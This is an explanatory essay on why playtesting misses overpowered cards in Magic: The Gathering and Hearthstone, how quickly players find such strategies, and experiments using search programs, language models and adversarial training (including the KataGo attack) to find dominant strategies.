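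MTG Wiki's *Copy cat* explains how the two cards form a loop. Saheeli copies the Guardian, and the copy resets Saheeli when it arrives. Saheeli comes back with fresh loyalty and an unused ability, so she can copy the Guardian again. A player can repeat this any number of times and attack with all the copies in the same turn. A player with the right cards in hand wins on the fourth turn.

Professionals recognised the pattern straight away. During previews, Patrick Chapin wrote at Star City Games that the combination was essentially Splinter Twin and Deceiver Exarch again, a pair that had both been legal in Standard for a few months in 2011. Chapin had already sketched a series of decks for it. The notes for a January 12 episode of the Magic Mics Podcast (2017) say that the full card list was published at 11 a.m. and list the Felidar combination at 2 p.m., which suggests that players took about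 three hours to find it. *Aether Revolt Banned and Restricted List Update* (Ullman, 2017) reports that by January 9, eleven days before the set's release, a popular theory was that Wizards would ban the combination in advance.

Wizards admitted that it had overlooked the loop. Hipsters of the Coast's *Dangerous Standard Looms* (2017) reported that Sam Stoddard, who worked on the development side, had said publicly that his team was unaware of it. The site could not tell whether the cause was a last-minute change or whether the two cards had been in the file together for months. Forsythe, by then senior design director, wrote when announcing the ban in April that "we shouldn't let combos like Saheeli-Felidar get out the door". In the full statement, which appears in Ullman's *Felidar Guardian Added to Standard Banned List* (2017), he promised improvements to internal testing but did not explain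 what had gone wrong.

The one clue comes from MTGGoldfish's *Future Future League*, a 2017 critique of Wizards' testing, which says the designers had noticed that the Guardian could form loops. The loop they mentioned used two Guardians, or one Guardian and a card that copies it, plus another card to profit from the repeated arrivals. If so, they were looking at the right card but found a clumsier loop than the one they missed. Many testers will recognise that finding one thing a card can do makes it feel as though somebody has checked the card.

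Wizards of the Coast was also slow to accept that players were right. In its *April 24, 2017, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2017), Forsythe left both cards legal because he did not want to "ban something that might ultimately not have been a problem". The company changed its mind two days later because of new online results.

### Companions

The ten companions of 2020 went wrong for a more basic reason. Players could keep a companion outside the deck if the deck obeyed a restriction printed on the card. This gave them the same eighth card every game, in addition to the seven drawn at random at the start, so they could build the whole deck around it without the usual risk of never drawing it.

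Wizards meant the restriction to offset the advantage of an extra card, but it was often easy to meet. Lurrus of the Dream-Den, for example, required every lasting card in the deck to cost two mana or less, and many fast decks barely had to change to comply. Forsythe told the games site The Loadout that the designers had "woefully underestimated" how much an extra card was worth compared with the difficulty of meeting the restrictions. He said it was the one thing he would go back and change. Wizards fixed the mechanic by making players pay three mana to put the companion into their hand before they could cast it.

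The designers knew exactly what companions did, but they required far too little of players in exchange for using them. Forsythe did not mention an untested change or an unnoticed combination.

### The causes

Late changes are the most common explanation. Wizards changed Nadu and Skullclamp after their last tests and redesigned Oko several times near the end of development. MTGGoldfish adds two examples from the 2016 set Kaladesh. Wizards made the set's vehicles much stronger after the league had finished testing them, and turned Aetherworks Marvel from a modest card into the centre of a leading deck. The evidence on the vehicles is mixed, because another Wizards article describes test versions of one of them, Smuggler's Copter, that sound even stronger than the printed card.

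A less obvious cause is that testers mostly try a card in the role they have in mind for it. Hawley gives the example of Field of the Dead, a land that Wizards designed to work with the card Scapeshift during the last months when both would be legal in Standard. The combination worked about as well as the team had hoped, but after Scapeshift left the format, Field of the Dead dominated without it. Veil of Summer was meant to be a safeguard against strategies that might become too strong, but it became a problem itself.

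This habit is partly deliberate. Mark Rosewater, the game's head designer, described the procedure in *The Nadu Situation*, written the week Nadu was banned. The competitive team decides which cards have a chance in tournaments, and the casual team looks for a role for the others. The competitive team can't test every card, so it tests those it thinks are most likely to matter. This is a sensible way to ration time, but it makes the first sorting decision very important. After Majors rewrote Nadu for Commander, nobody had the job of testing it for Modern tournaments.

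The testers' decks provide some independent evidence. Stoddard used to publish a selection of them for each set, and MTGGoldfish reviewed two of these selections. Smuggler's Copter, which players soon put in nearly every deck, was in only four of the 13 Kaladesh decks, and one of those had only two copies. Emrakul, the Promised End, which Wizards banned together with the Copter in January 2017, was in one of 17 decks from an earlier set. MTGGoldfish's critic thought the decks looked like enjoyable ways to try out new cards rather than attempts to break the format. The selections may not be representative, since Stoddard chose what to publish. But the testers built these decks before they knew which cards would cause trouble, so hindsight cannot have influenced the designs.

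Old cards outside the scope of the test were decisive only for Nadu. Rosewater explained that Wizards considers free abilities broken and no longer makes them, but they survive in formats with older cards. A designer who works mostly with new cards can easily forget that they exist. This cause should not be overstated, because designers also missed Felidar Guardian's loop with Saheeli Rai, a card from the preceding set that was within the scope of the test. The league also tested Aether Revolt, Felidar Guardian's set, at about the time that Wizards was banning Splinter Twin, the card behind the older version of the loop, in Modern.

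Designers also take some risks deliberately. Majors named Ugin's Labyrinth and Chthonian Nightmare as cards that his team had released "with eyes wide open". Ugin's Labyrinth is a land that can produce two mana instead of one if its owner sets aside an expensive colourless card, which is possible on the first turn of a game. The designers knew that it might go wrong and decided that the excitement was worth the risk, so a ban on it would not count as a failed prediction. Similarly, when asked about the set that contained Felidar Guardian, Rosewater (2017) wrote in *Odds & Ends* that a set about inventors had seemed a good time to encourage combination decks.

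Companions fit none of these causes, and Oko fits only partly. Both times the designers had the relevant facts but misjudged how much an effect was worth, so more time to look for hidden combinations would not have helped much.

### The card that testers caught

Majors also described a success with Amped Raptor, another creature in Modern Horizons 3. It originally had an ability close to cascade, which reveals cards from the top of the deck until it reaches one with a lower mana cost, then lets the player cast that card without spending mana. Testers built a deck that used the ability to cast Glimpse of Tomorrow, a spell that shuffles everything its owner has in play into the deck and replaces it with cards from the top. The deck was not too strong, but its turns were very long and no fun to sit through.

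The designers changed Amped Raptor several times, and the deck survived each change. In the end they had to redesign the card.

Amped Raptor and Nadu make an unusually fair comparison because they were in the same set, had the same testers and threatened the game in a similar way, with long turns that the opponent could only watch. While the contractors were playing, the file contained the dangerous version of Amped Raptor but not that of Nadu. Majors believes that they would have done better with Nadu too if they had had the chance. He is probably right, given how fast the public found the combination. Still, one pair of cards is weak evidence, and the testers did not need to search for Amped Raptor's problem because they ran into it whenever somebody played the deck.

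### How far to trust the explanations

Almost everything known about Amped Raptor comes from an apology for a different card. Designers write at length about cards they ban, but have little reason to write about a dangerous card they fixed quietly. Their explanations can therefore show how a failure happened, but not how often the same circumstances end well.

It is hard to say how much a late change raises the risk of misjudging a card, because Wizards has not published the share of cards it changes late. Designers described late changes in three of the five cases above (Nadu, Skullclamp and Oko). If Wizards changes a share q of all cards late, these numbers imply that late-changed cards are 1.5 × (1 − q)/q times as likely to be misjudged as other cards. That is 1.5 times as likely if half of all cards change late, and about 28 times if one in twenty does. Anything in that range is possible,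 since five famous cases are not a random sample.

The designers also have reputations to protect, and blaming a late change helps protect them because it suggests that testers would have caught the problem if they had seen it. An admission that skilled people examined a card and did not understand it is more embarrassing, and so more believable. By that standard, Hawley on Oko, Forsythe on companions and Stoddard on Felidar Guardian deserve more trust than a designer who blames a late change. Majors did describe a failure of process, but he also volunteered that he had been unsure about the card and let it through.

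The two official accounts of Nadu show how a writer's position can affect the explanation. Majors traced the problem to a worry about Commander and a wish to please Commander players. Rosewater insisted that designing for Commander did not break the card, and blamed the missed interaction with free abilities. Both accounts are accurate, but Rosewater's also defends the policy of designing cards for Commander, which players were demanding that Wizards end.

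Another problem is that designers' reviews can omit the cards they misjudged. Rosewater's yearly review, published as Wizards of the Coast's *State of Design 2017* (2017), came out four months after the Felidar Guardian ban. In it he regretted mistakes, "some of which we should have foreseen", and discussed why sets full of artifacts keep leading to bans. He wrote that Standard's troubles were getting outside his area of expertise, which may be fair, since testing was another team's job, but he did not mention Felidar Guardian, the most conspicuous misjudgment of the year.

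Most ban announcements explain how a card affects the format but not how it passed testing. For example, Star City Games reported that when Wizards banned Monstrous Rage in 2025, its designers said they wanted red decks to struggle against bigger creatures, but the card made blocking pointless. That is a good reason for a ban, but it doesn't show what the testers had thought of the card.

### The dispute over late changes

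After Nadu, many players demanded that Wizards stop changing cards at the last minute. Rosewater replied that there will always be a last day for changes, and that moving it earlier would leave less time for the cycle of playing, getting feedback and improving. He wrote that Wizards makes a great many late changes and that the vast majority improve the game. Without them, he argued, more broken cards would be released and many more cards would be unplayable. He compared the critics to people who judge aeroplanes by the news, where they appear only when something has gone wrong.

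He is right that outsiders see only the failures, and Amped Raptor is good evidence that corrections matter. But Wizards redesigned the card during testing, so it does not show that untested changes are safe. If anything, it shows that they are risky, because the first few repairs looked reasonable but failed, and the team found out only because people kept playing with the card.

Rosewater also wrote that mistakes were "a truly small percentage of the changes". But if each set gets enough late changes, even a low error rate per change can leave a bad card in a large share of sets, just as bans on a small share of cards can affect a large share of sets.

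The critics' proposals have weaknesses too. In 2004 a player named Jon Kaus demanded that Wizards test every card in its final form before printing. An editor at Star City Games called this impossible with the available staff and time. The contributor who answered Kaus added that such testing would usually prove nothing, because it rarely matters in tournaments whether a beast that takes a lot of mana to play has 3 toughness or 4. That is true of most cards, but Skullclamp's last change was also to its numbers and looked just as minor.

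MTGGoldfish made a more moderate proposal in 2017. It accepted that Wizards could not eliminate late changes but wanted to keep them for extreme cases. It also proposed hiring a team of professionals and setting aside days for testers to do the most absurd thing possible with a single card. Wizards did recruit professionals for Play Design that year, and Oko and the companions came out afterwards. In 2020, Flipside Gaming's *How to Fix Play Design* concluded that the new team had not kept its promise. That is harsh, because nobody outside Wizards knows what the team prevented, but the cards released after 2017 do suggest that hiring better players was not enough.

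A reader who replied to a repost of *The Nadu Situation* may have given the best answer to Rosewater by asking what would be so bad about releasing a weak card. Most cards in a set are weak and quickly forgotten. If the designers had removed flash from Nadu without adding anything, the card would have been dull but would not have caused a crisis. Rosewater treats all late changes alike in his defence, but removing something from a card is usually much safer than adding an untested ability.

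Weakening a card late in design is not always safe. Skullclamp's designers cut its toughness bonus from +2 to −1, which appeared to weaken it but produced one of the strongest cards in the game's history. A rule that permitted only late weakenings would have allowed the change. Majors' rule would work better because it depends on whether the designers understand the new version, not on whether they think it is weaker. Nadu would have failed that test, by Majors' own admission, but Skullclamp might still have passed because its designers thought they understood it.

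## How quickly players find what testers missed

Blizzard makes each set of new cards for Hearthstone, its digital card game, in 28 weeks. One team spends the first 14 weeks on themes and mechanics, and a second team, which includes world-class players, spends the last 14 adjusting the cards. Dean Ayala, one of the game's designers, said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Balancing Hearthstone* that in the first 30 seconds after release, the public has "played 100 times more than we did in 14 weeks".

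This was a spoken estimate with no figures to support it, and it almost certainly isn't literally true. If ten testers each played only ten hours a week, they would play 1,400 hours in 14 weeks, and the public would need 140,000 hours to play 100 times as much. Almost 17 million people would have to play at once to reach that total in 30 seconds. With 100,000 people playing, it would take about an hour and a half, which still gives a publisher very little time to react.

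Magic's testers may have kept their lead slightly longer. A writer for Hipsters of the Coast (2017) watched the practice room of Magic Online, an older digital version of the game, and saw two to four Standard matches start every minute. Even one a minute would make 2,880 matches in two days. The writer guessed that Wizards' testers played a few thousand matches in the months before a set was final, often with cards still changing.

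Most players copy decks that already win, so a hundred times as many games does not produce a hundred times as many ideas. But copying helps show quickly which ideas are good. In 2015 Wizards asked the website MTGGoldfish to stop compiling large numbers of Magic Online results, because it believed such analysis helped players solve a format too soon. How quickly players discover good ideas therefore depends partly on how much they know about each other's results.

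### Demon Hunter

On April 7, 2020, Blizzard released Demon Hunter, the first new Hearthstone class since the game came out in 2014. Each deck belongs to a class, which has its own cards. Complaints began almost immediately, and the next day Blizzard announced that it would weaken four of the new cards. This was the fastest correction in the game's early history, and it involved no hidden combination of cards. According to PC Gamer's *Hearthstone's Demon Hunter class is already getting nerfed*, Blizzard had never before announced such changes within 24 hours of a release, and its previous record was more than a week.

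Out of Cards' *Demon Hunter Nerfs* (2020) dates the patch to April 9 and lists these changes:

| Card | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull of Gul'dan | Mana cost | 5 | 6 |
| Imprisoned Antaen | Mana cost | 5 | 6 |
| Eye Beam | Reduced mana cost when played from either end of the hand | 0 | 1 |
| Aldrachi Warblades | Number of attacks before the weapon breaks | 3 | 2 |

Hearthstone players normally gain one more mana each turn, so raising a card's cost from five to six usually delays it by a turn. Blizzard also made 15 Demon Hunter cards appear less often in Arena, a mode where players build decks from random choices.

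Reports differ on how far ahead Demon Hunter was. Blizzard Watch gave it a win rate of up to 56% on the first day, against 50–51% for the next classes. Those figures came from HSReplay, which collects results from players who install its add-on. A forum post quoted by PC Gamer gave 58%, against 49% for the next class. Another player wrote on Twitter that no other class had reached 45% on the second day. HSReplay is the best of these sources because its method of collecting results is known, though people who install a tracker are probably keener than the average player. A day after the nerfs, its data put Demon Hunter between third and sixth.

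Discovering this problem took no special skill. A new class attracts players on its first day, and if its cards are generally too strong, its average win rate soon shows it. The small changes also suggest that the testers had misjudged numbers rather than overlooked a strange interaction. Ayala told players to expect frequent changes over the next few weeks, so Blizzard may have knowingly accepted more risk than a company that prints its cards could.

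### Two days of data on Felidar Guardian

When Wizards of the Coast considered banning Felidar Guardian in April 2017, players had known about its endless loop with Saheeli Rai since January. Nobody knew whether the cards in the next set, Amonkhet, would help other decks beat the loop. On April 24 Wizards announced no changes to Standard. It planned to review the format again a few weeks after the Pro Tour in May, and its next announcement was scheduled for June 14.

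On the same day, Wizards released Amonkhet on Magic Online, four days before the paper cards officially went on sale. It had never released a set online first. By April 26 it had decided to ban Felidar Guardian. In the statement Ullman quotes, Forsythe wrote that the company had expected to need a few weeks to understand the new metagame, but it had taken two days. In online leagues, where players compete in runs of five matches, about 40% of the decks that won at least four used the combination. Mardu Vehicles, the deck that had done most to limit its success, was falling behind.

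The 40% figure doesn't show how well the combination performed unless we also know what share of players brought it. If 40% did, it performed no better than average. Forsythe wrote that its share of the metagame and its ratio of wins to losses had both risen, but he gave neither number. Hipsters of the Coast also cautioned that established decks always do well in the first days after a release, before players have tuned the new ones.

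But Wizards had more evidence than those two days of data. It had watched the deck for months, and many of the professionals it consulted agreed that there was a problem. The early results mainly showed that Amonkhet would not solve it. Two days of similar data on an unfamiliar card would have been much weaker grounds for a ban.

Players found the combination within hours, but the ban came about 14 weeks after release. Using the ban date to estimate discovery time would therefore overstate it by a factor of hundreds.

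### Cards that players recognised in previews

Players sometimes recognise a dangerous card before they can buy it. The Fantasticar costs three mana. When its owner casts a fourth non-creature spell in one turn, they can exchange it for four flying creatures that attack immediately. Together they deal 16 damage to an opponent who normally starts with 20 life. According to MTG Rocks' *Best MTG Marvel Super Heroes Constructed Cards* (2026), the public had seen every card in the release by June 12, 2026, two weeks before it went on sale.

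Wargamer's *Could this comic book car break MTG's most powerful formats?*, published before the release, explained how a Vintage player could do all this on the first turn. Mishra's Workshop, an old land, would provide the mana for The Fantasticar, which counts as the first of the four spells. Cards that need no mana would supply the other three. The writer expected Legacy players to find it only slightly harder.

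Klomparens and Klomparens were less worried about Legacy than about Vintage, but Wizards banned the card in Legacy about six weeks after release. It had done well in Doomsday, a combination deck that already used many low-mana spells, but also in decks that could win slowly without it and in decks made mostly of colourless artifacts. The designers wrote that no single countermeasure worked against such different decks.

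Players could see the explosive turn by reading the card, but they had to play with it to learn how many kinds of deck it would improve. They also worked out Nadu in two stages, finding the combination during previews and building the best deck while preparing for the Pro Tour.

Another card from the same release got an even faster response. Hawkeye's Bow is equipment that lets a creature deal one damage whenever it taps. Tapping a creature means turning its card sideways to use it, and it normally stays that way until its owner's next turn. But Seeker of Skybreak, a creature from 1997, can tap to untap any creature, including itself. If the Seeker carries the Bow, its owner can keep tapping and untapping it until the opponent loses.

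Players spotted the combination during previews. Paige Smith, a member of the panel that oversees Pauper, published several possible decks for it in CoolStuffInc (2026) on June 16, ten days before release. She wanted people to improve the decks so the panel could quickly learn whether the combination was too strong. The company that runs Magic Online added Pauper tournaments and sent the panel league results every day.

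On June 29 Wizards banned Seeker of Skybreak in Pauper. Verhey (2026) explained for the panel that a deck with the combination had won all three online tournaments held so far. He acknowledged that the metagame was far from settled and that novelty might have made the deck unusually popular. But the panel disliked low-mana two-card combinations that win so early, and was almost certain it would soon have to ban one of these cards anyway. Waiting until August would have let the deck distort two large Pauper tournaments.

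### A ban without tournament results

In August 2026 Wizards acted on a deck's strong online results before it had been played in any top-level tournaments. The deck, Selesnya Offense, was winning over 57% of its matches on MTG Arena. It was built around Badgermole Cub, a creature that takes little mana to play and gives its owner a large mana advantage. For two months, the most ambitious players had mostly been preparing for Modern, the format of both the Pro Tour and the current qualifying tournaments. Klomparens and Klomparens wrote that this left their picture of Standard "fuzzier" than it would have been otherwise.

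Wizards banned Badgermole Cub before a new season of qualifiers brought competitive players back to Standard, instead of waiting for the results. One reason was that the numbers for Selesnya Offense, which played the card, closely resembled those of an earlier deck when Wizards banned its main card, Vivi Ornitier. Another was that opponents had already had months to learn how to beat Badgermole Cub. An entirely new deck's win rate often falls as opponents learn to play against it, but Selesnya Offense was the latest version of a familiar deck.

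Players had taken a while to reach this version. They had built several green decks with Badgermole Cub since its release in November 2025, and the new one used Practiced Offense, a card from a spring set. In late June the designers still thought that many different decks could win in Standard. Ordinary players on Arena then found the stronger version without much help from professionals. The lack of tournaments did not prevent this, but it left Wizards unsure how good the deck would be against the best players.

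Win rate alone is not enough to decide whether a ban is needed. In the same announcement, the designers discussed Eldrazi Trudge, a Modern deck that a group of professionals had just played at the Pro Tour with a 65% win rate. They banned none of its cards. Modern decks often have one excellent weekend and then fade, and later Magic Online results suggested that this one was settling down. A year earlier, the only deck with more than one player in the top eight of a Modern Pro Tour had practically disappeared afterwards.

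No one can now check whether Selesnya Offense would have dominated the qualifiers. Wizards of the Coast made no changes to Standard in October or in its November announcement, but one would expect that whether the August bans worked or the format would have been fine without them.

### Discoveries that took years

Candelabra of Tawnos is at the other extreme. The card came out in 1994, and Wizards banned it in Legacy in June 2026. Its owner can spend mana to untap the same number of lands and use them again. This gains nothing with an ordinary land, which gives one mana, but with a land that gives three, the owner spends one mana to get three more.

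Players had long known that the card could be dangerous. Around 2011, after Wizards unbanned another card, Time Spiral, the brothers Alix and Jesse Hatfield made Candelabra part of one of Legacy's strongest decks, though it did not ruin the format. The 2026 deck, Colorless Tron, used lands that produce extra mana when a player has a matching set, along with newer cards that make the set easier to complete or give the player something powerful to spend the mana on. In late May, both finalists in a major online tournament played the deck. Its win rate did not fall as more people took it up, which persuaded the designers to act.

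Candelabra's 32 years are therefore a very misleading measure of discovery time, because some of the cards in the 2026 deck did not exist for most of that period. The table below shows the time to each ban from the release of both the oldest and the newest important cards. Where several old cards would work, it uses one well-known example.

| Strategy | Time since oldest card | Time since newest card |
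|---|---|---|
| Seeker of Skybreak with Hawkeye's Bow | almost 29 years | 3 days |
| The Fantasticar with Dark Ritual | 33 years | 45 days |
| Abuelo's Awakening with cards from Tarkir: Dragonstorm | 19 months | 80 days |
| Felidar Guardian with Saheeli Rai | 7 months | about 14 weeks |
| Candelabra of Tawnos in Colorless Tron with Ugin, Eye of the Storms | 32 years | about 14 months |

The delays in the last column still range from three days to over a year, and they include the time Wizards took to decide, but the wait has fallen from decades to months. The table also shows that a card's long harmless history is poor evidence of safety when new cards keep arriving. Verhey gave this as a reason for banning the Seeker and leaving the Bow legal. Wizards no longer makes creatures that can untap themselves as the Seeker does, and many future cards might combine with it.

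Players make some discoveries slowly even after all the cards are available. In the June 2026 announcement, Klomparens and Klomparens described Four-Color Control, a Standard deck that depended on a card from the spring set. It had attracted little interest by that set's Pro Tour, but by the second half of May it was the second most played deck at high-level Standard tournaments. They wrote that players now needed months to explore Standard because its card pool allowed so many strategies. They presented this as good news, since a format that takes longer to solve stays interesting for longer. It also makes the first few weeks after a release a less reliable test.

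Hearthstone has slow cases too, although its players can share results instantly. Keaton Gill, a senior designer, listed several in a question-and-answer session that Out of Cards transcribed. Gill had to convince colleagues that Quest Priest, a deck whose final reward destroyed the opponent's hero, was weak enough to release. It was weak at first but later became a reasonable deck. Boar Priest became playable after Blizzard added more ways to draw cards and some of the stronger opposing decks lost cards when older sets left the format.

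Players had treated Deck of Lunacy as a joke, but Gill said it became the most defining card in the game when older sets rotated out. The deck that used it peaked at over 40% of play. Blizzard had made the card stronger partly by removing other cards, so a tester who checked only what each new set added could have missed the problem.

Gill also named a Shaman deck that he had not come close to finding in testing. When a player asked whether the testers knew of any strong decks the public had not discovered, he replied that "players basically find everything, and if they don't, we probably didn't either". Nobody can measure the discovery time of a strategy that neither group has found, so any average based on known cases leaves out the slowest discoveries and will be too short.

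### When a nerf is not a miss

Patch notes give exact dates and changes, but they are an imperfect record of what testers missed. Ayala told GamesIndustry.biz that Blizzard bases most of its changes on how players feel about a deck, and that many nerfs hit decks winning about 48% of their matches. The designers may have judged the strength of those decks correctly and misjudged only how annoying they would be.

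Ayala also said that a 65% win rate would not matter if everyone was having a good time. So a list of nerfs can include weak decks that people hated and leave out strong ones that people enjoyed. But if players complain that a deck is too strong and the data show that several others beat it, Blizzard is likely to leave it alone and let players work out how to beat it themselves. Ayala worried that if his team nerfed cards too often, people would stop looking for ways to beat strong decks and wait for the next patch.

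Testers are more likely to have missed Demon Hunter's strength than the problems behind most nerfs, because outside data showed the whole class far ahead on its first day. It is harder to say which of its cards they misjudged. Blizzard Watch's writer thought Skull of Gul'dan was obviously too strong, but was surprised that Imprisoned Antaen was nerfed, because it had not seemed especially powerful in play. Blizzard had data that the writer lacked, and its patch notes gave the cards' new numbers without the win rates behind the changes.

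## Experiments that use programs to search games for strong strategies

Players overtake testers partly because there are so many of them, but a publisher could use software to play more games. In 2026, AI agents built a simulator of Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player version of Hearthstone in which players buy creatures that then fight automatically. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that one processor core completes 190 to 280 games a second, or 16 to 24 million a day, when simple scripted players fill the seats. If testers lacked only volume, a few computers could play the missing games before release.

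### How a program searches for strong decks

Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, searched for decks among the 171 cards that each Hearthstone class could use from the game's two original sets. These cards allow about 1.42 × 10^35 different decks per class, far too many to try. The researchers used an evolutionary search, which keeps good decks and varies them:

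1. The search starts with some legal decks of 30 cards.
2. A playing program plays 200 games with each deck. The deck's score is the total difference between the two players' remaining health, so a crushing win counts for more than a narrow one.
3. The search places each deck on a grid according to the average mana cost of its cards and how much those costs vary. It keeps only the best deck in each square.
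4. It copies a deck from the grid, replaces some cards at random (one card half of the time, two a quarter of the time, and so on) and returns to step 2.

The grid stops one good deck from taking over the search, because a slow deck full of high-mana cards competes only with similar decks. Each run tried 10,000 decks in two million games. Fontaine and colleagues tested a fast attacking style and a slower controlling style for each of three classes, under three sets of conditions, for a total of 18 runs and 36 million games.

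The search found strong decks at many different mana costs, but some cards appeared repeatedly. Sunwalker was in 99% of the best slow Paladin decks, which a designer would want to know before release.

The researchers then weakened six common cards, strengthened another and searched again. Sunwalker fell to 28.8% of slow Paladin decks, but Explosive Shot, which now needed two more mana to play, rose from 70% to 83% of slow Hunter decks. The playing program looks no further than the end of its own turn, so the higher mana cost may have helped by making it keep the card until there were more creatures to hit. The change may also have moved decks with the card to a part of the grid with less competition. Either way, the rise was probably a quirk of the search, and human players are unlikely to have welcomed the higher mana cost.

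Fontaine and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on one playing program. They chose three classes with a reputation for supporting both fast and slow styles, but the slow style beat the fast one in all three, and the fast Hunter lost to every other deck. Perhaps the fast decks were weak, but the program may have played them badly. A program that plans one turn at a time would probably also have underrated Quest Priest, the Hearthstone deck that spent much of the game working towards a final reward.

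### Searching for balanced rules

Programs can also search for changes to the cards. In *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta*, de Mesentier Silva, Fontaine and colleagues (2019) took three decks from the earlier experiment and searched for small card changes that would bring every match-up close to a 50% win rate. The decks stayed fixed, which is a serious limitation because players respond to a nerf by building new decks. When Fontaine and colleagues had changed the seven cards in their own earlier search, Flesheating Ghoul, which they left unchanged, went from appearing in at most a quarter of the fast Paladin decks to appearing in all of them.

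Later researchers considered the whole metagame. In *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020) let a designer specify how strategies should fare against one another, then used simulated games to adjust the rules towards that target. They demonstrated the method on variants of rock-paper-scissors and a fighting game. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) proposed a way to predict how players' choices would shift after a change, and tested it on past changes in online Pokémon battles.

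In *RuleSmith* (2026), language models played a small strategy game between an Empire and a group of Nomads, and a separate program adjusted twelve numbers in the rules. The Empire won every game under the initial rules and 51 out of 100 after about 3,500 games of adjustment.

The balance depended on who was playing. One set of rules gave a nearly even contest when a larger model played the Empire and a smaller one played the Nomads. With the models swapped, the Empire won only 6% of games. Three people also played the models under rules tuned for evenly matched models, and won 103 of 120 games. In 60 games between humans, the Empire won 53%, so the balance carried over to human play. But three people may not have found the best strategy for either side, and a better strategy could reveal that the game is unbalanced.

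### Language models as testers

Language models have quickly become useful game testers. In 2025, Zhao and Tang were still converting pictures of a match-three puzzle into numbers so that a model could suggest moves (*Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest*). In November 2026, Maniar and Banatt of the game studio Riot Games described an agent that completes the main quest of an unpublished role-playing game with no instruction except to win (*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*). The agent plays for more than 45 minutes, reports bugs and costs a median of $0.69 per run. A second program turns a successful run into a script that can test later versions of the game without a language model.

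This shows that a player can finish the quest, but not whether one strategy is much too strong. Most of the timed runs skipped the fights. To find a dominant strategy, a tester has to play well, and language models can fail at this even when they know the rules. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) tested language models on a card game, with a prompt that stated the rule behind the strongest move for gaining time on an opponent. Two openly available models used the move in 0.6% and 3.7% of their attacks, while agents that had learned by playing one another used it in 31.9%.

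A tester could also have a language model read the cards and look for dangerous combinations. Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs*, tested this on 5,625 ordered pairs of cards from the game Slay the Spire. The models were good at recognising pairs that did not affect each other but poor at recognising pairs that helped or hindered each other, which are the ones a tester needs to find. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about what a publisher could do today.

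Language models are better at building a specialised program to play a game than at playing the game themselves. In 20 days, Ma and Wang's agents reproduced all 978 cards, heroes and other objects in the current version of Battlegrounds and trained a program to play it. The human in charge sent 418 messages. The program's rating on the public ladder rose from 6,000 to about 15,000. Its average finishing place among eight players was 1.60 in its last 20 recorded results, compared with 2.34 for the server's ten highest-rated players. On a test of individual decisions, the program got 91% right and the best language model got 63%.

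Weak playing programs are therefore no longer the obstacle they were in 2019. But this program learned against opponents modelled on top human players, and the agents adjusted those opponents to match the ones it met on the ladder. With the same amount of training, this adjustment raised its share of first places in simulated games from 20.9% to 27.2%. Live games also led to 184 fixes to the simulator, the opponents and other parts of the system. Ma and Wang warn that a program can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes instead of getting better at the game. The publisher of a digital game already has the real rules in software, but before release it has no record of how people play with the new cards.

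### Repeating a search without getting new answers

The clearest evidence that running more searches isn't enough comes from an ice hockey game. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of EA Sports NHL 26. They trained a program to control a skater and rewarded it for scoring, in 20 separate runs with different random starting conditions. The runs produced only two strategies. Nine ended with the same kind of shot from the left, and eleven with a backhand from the right.

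The researchers then changed only the reward, so that each new skater got nothing for scoring with the same type of shot as an earlier skater from within two metres of the same spot. Two searches of this kind found both of the original strategies and eight more. Ten runs took 14 hours on one PC. When the researchers extended one search to 30 runs, the last 11 added only three usable strategies.

Six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. These exploits were still in the game because the researchers used an outdated version. The search reproduced some of the testers' work, but there is no evidence that it found an exploit they had missed. Each of the two searches also found a strategy that the other did not, so an exploit's absence from a second search does not guarantee that a developer has fixed it.

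Someone also has to define what makes two strategies different in this kind of search. In the hockey game, strategies were distinguished by the type and position of the shot. Some skaters then learned to score without shooting, which the researchers had not expected and which initially caused a bug in their records. Fontaine and colleagues sorted decks by mana cost, so two decks with the same costs but completely different ways of winning would have competed for one square on the grid.

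Testing a new strategy against a varied set of opponents can still mean testing it mostly against mediocre ones. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) used 16 Pokémon teams hand-picked to cover the main styles of play. In its ranking of 648 teams, based on 18,000 simulated games, those 16 placed anywhere from 3rd to 459th. The typical team played 48 games, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on its raw win rate. That is too imprecise to distinguish a deck with a 57% win rate, like the one that prompted Wizards' August 2026 bans, from an average deck.

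### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, far better than any human. It had learned from 56.6 million games against itself, but those games had not uncovered all of its serious weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The new program played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network for its choice of move in any position, but couldn't see the network's weights. Its training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the new program was winning more than half of its games.

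The first opponent won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of its games, but only when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this strategy with a simple rule and trained a new opponent, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

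KataGo normally searches possible continuations before it moves, and each step of the search is called a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the new opponent beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. The opponent had trained on 1.01 million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but its training used about 14% as much computing.

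The opponent played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it, but people could copy its trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others used the same trick against several other leading programs.

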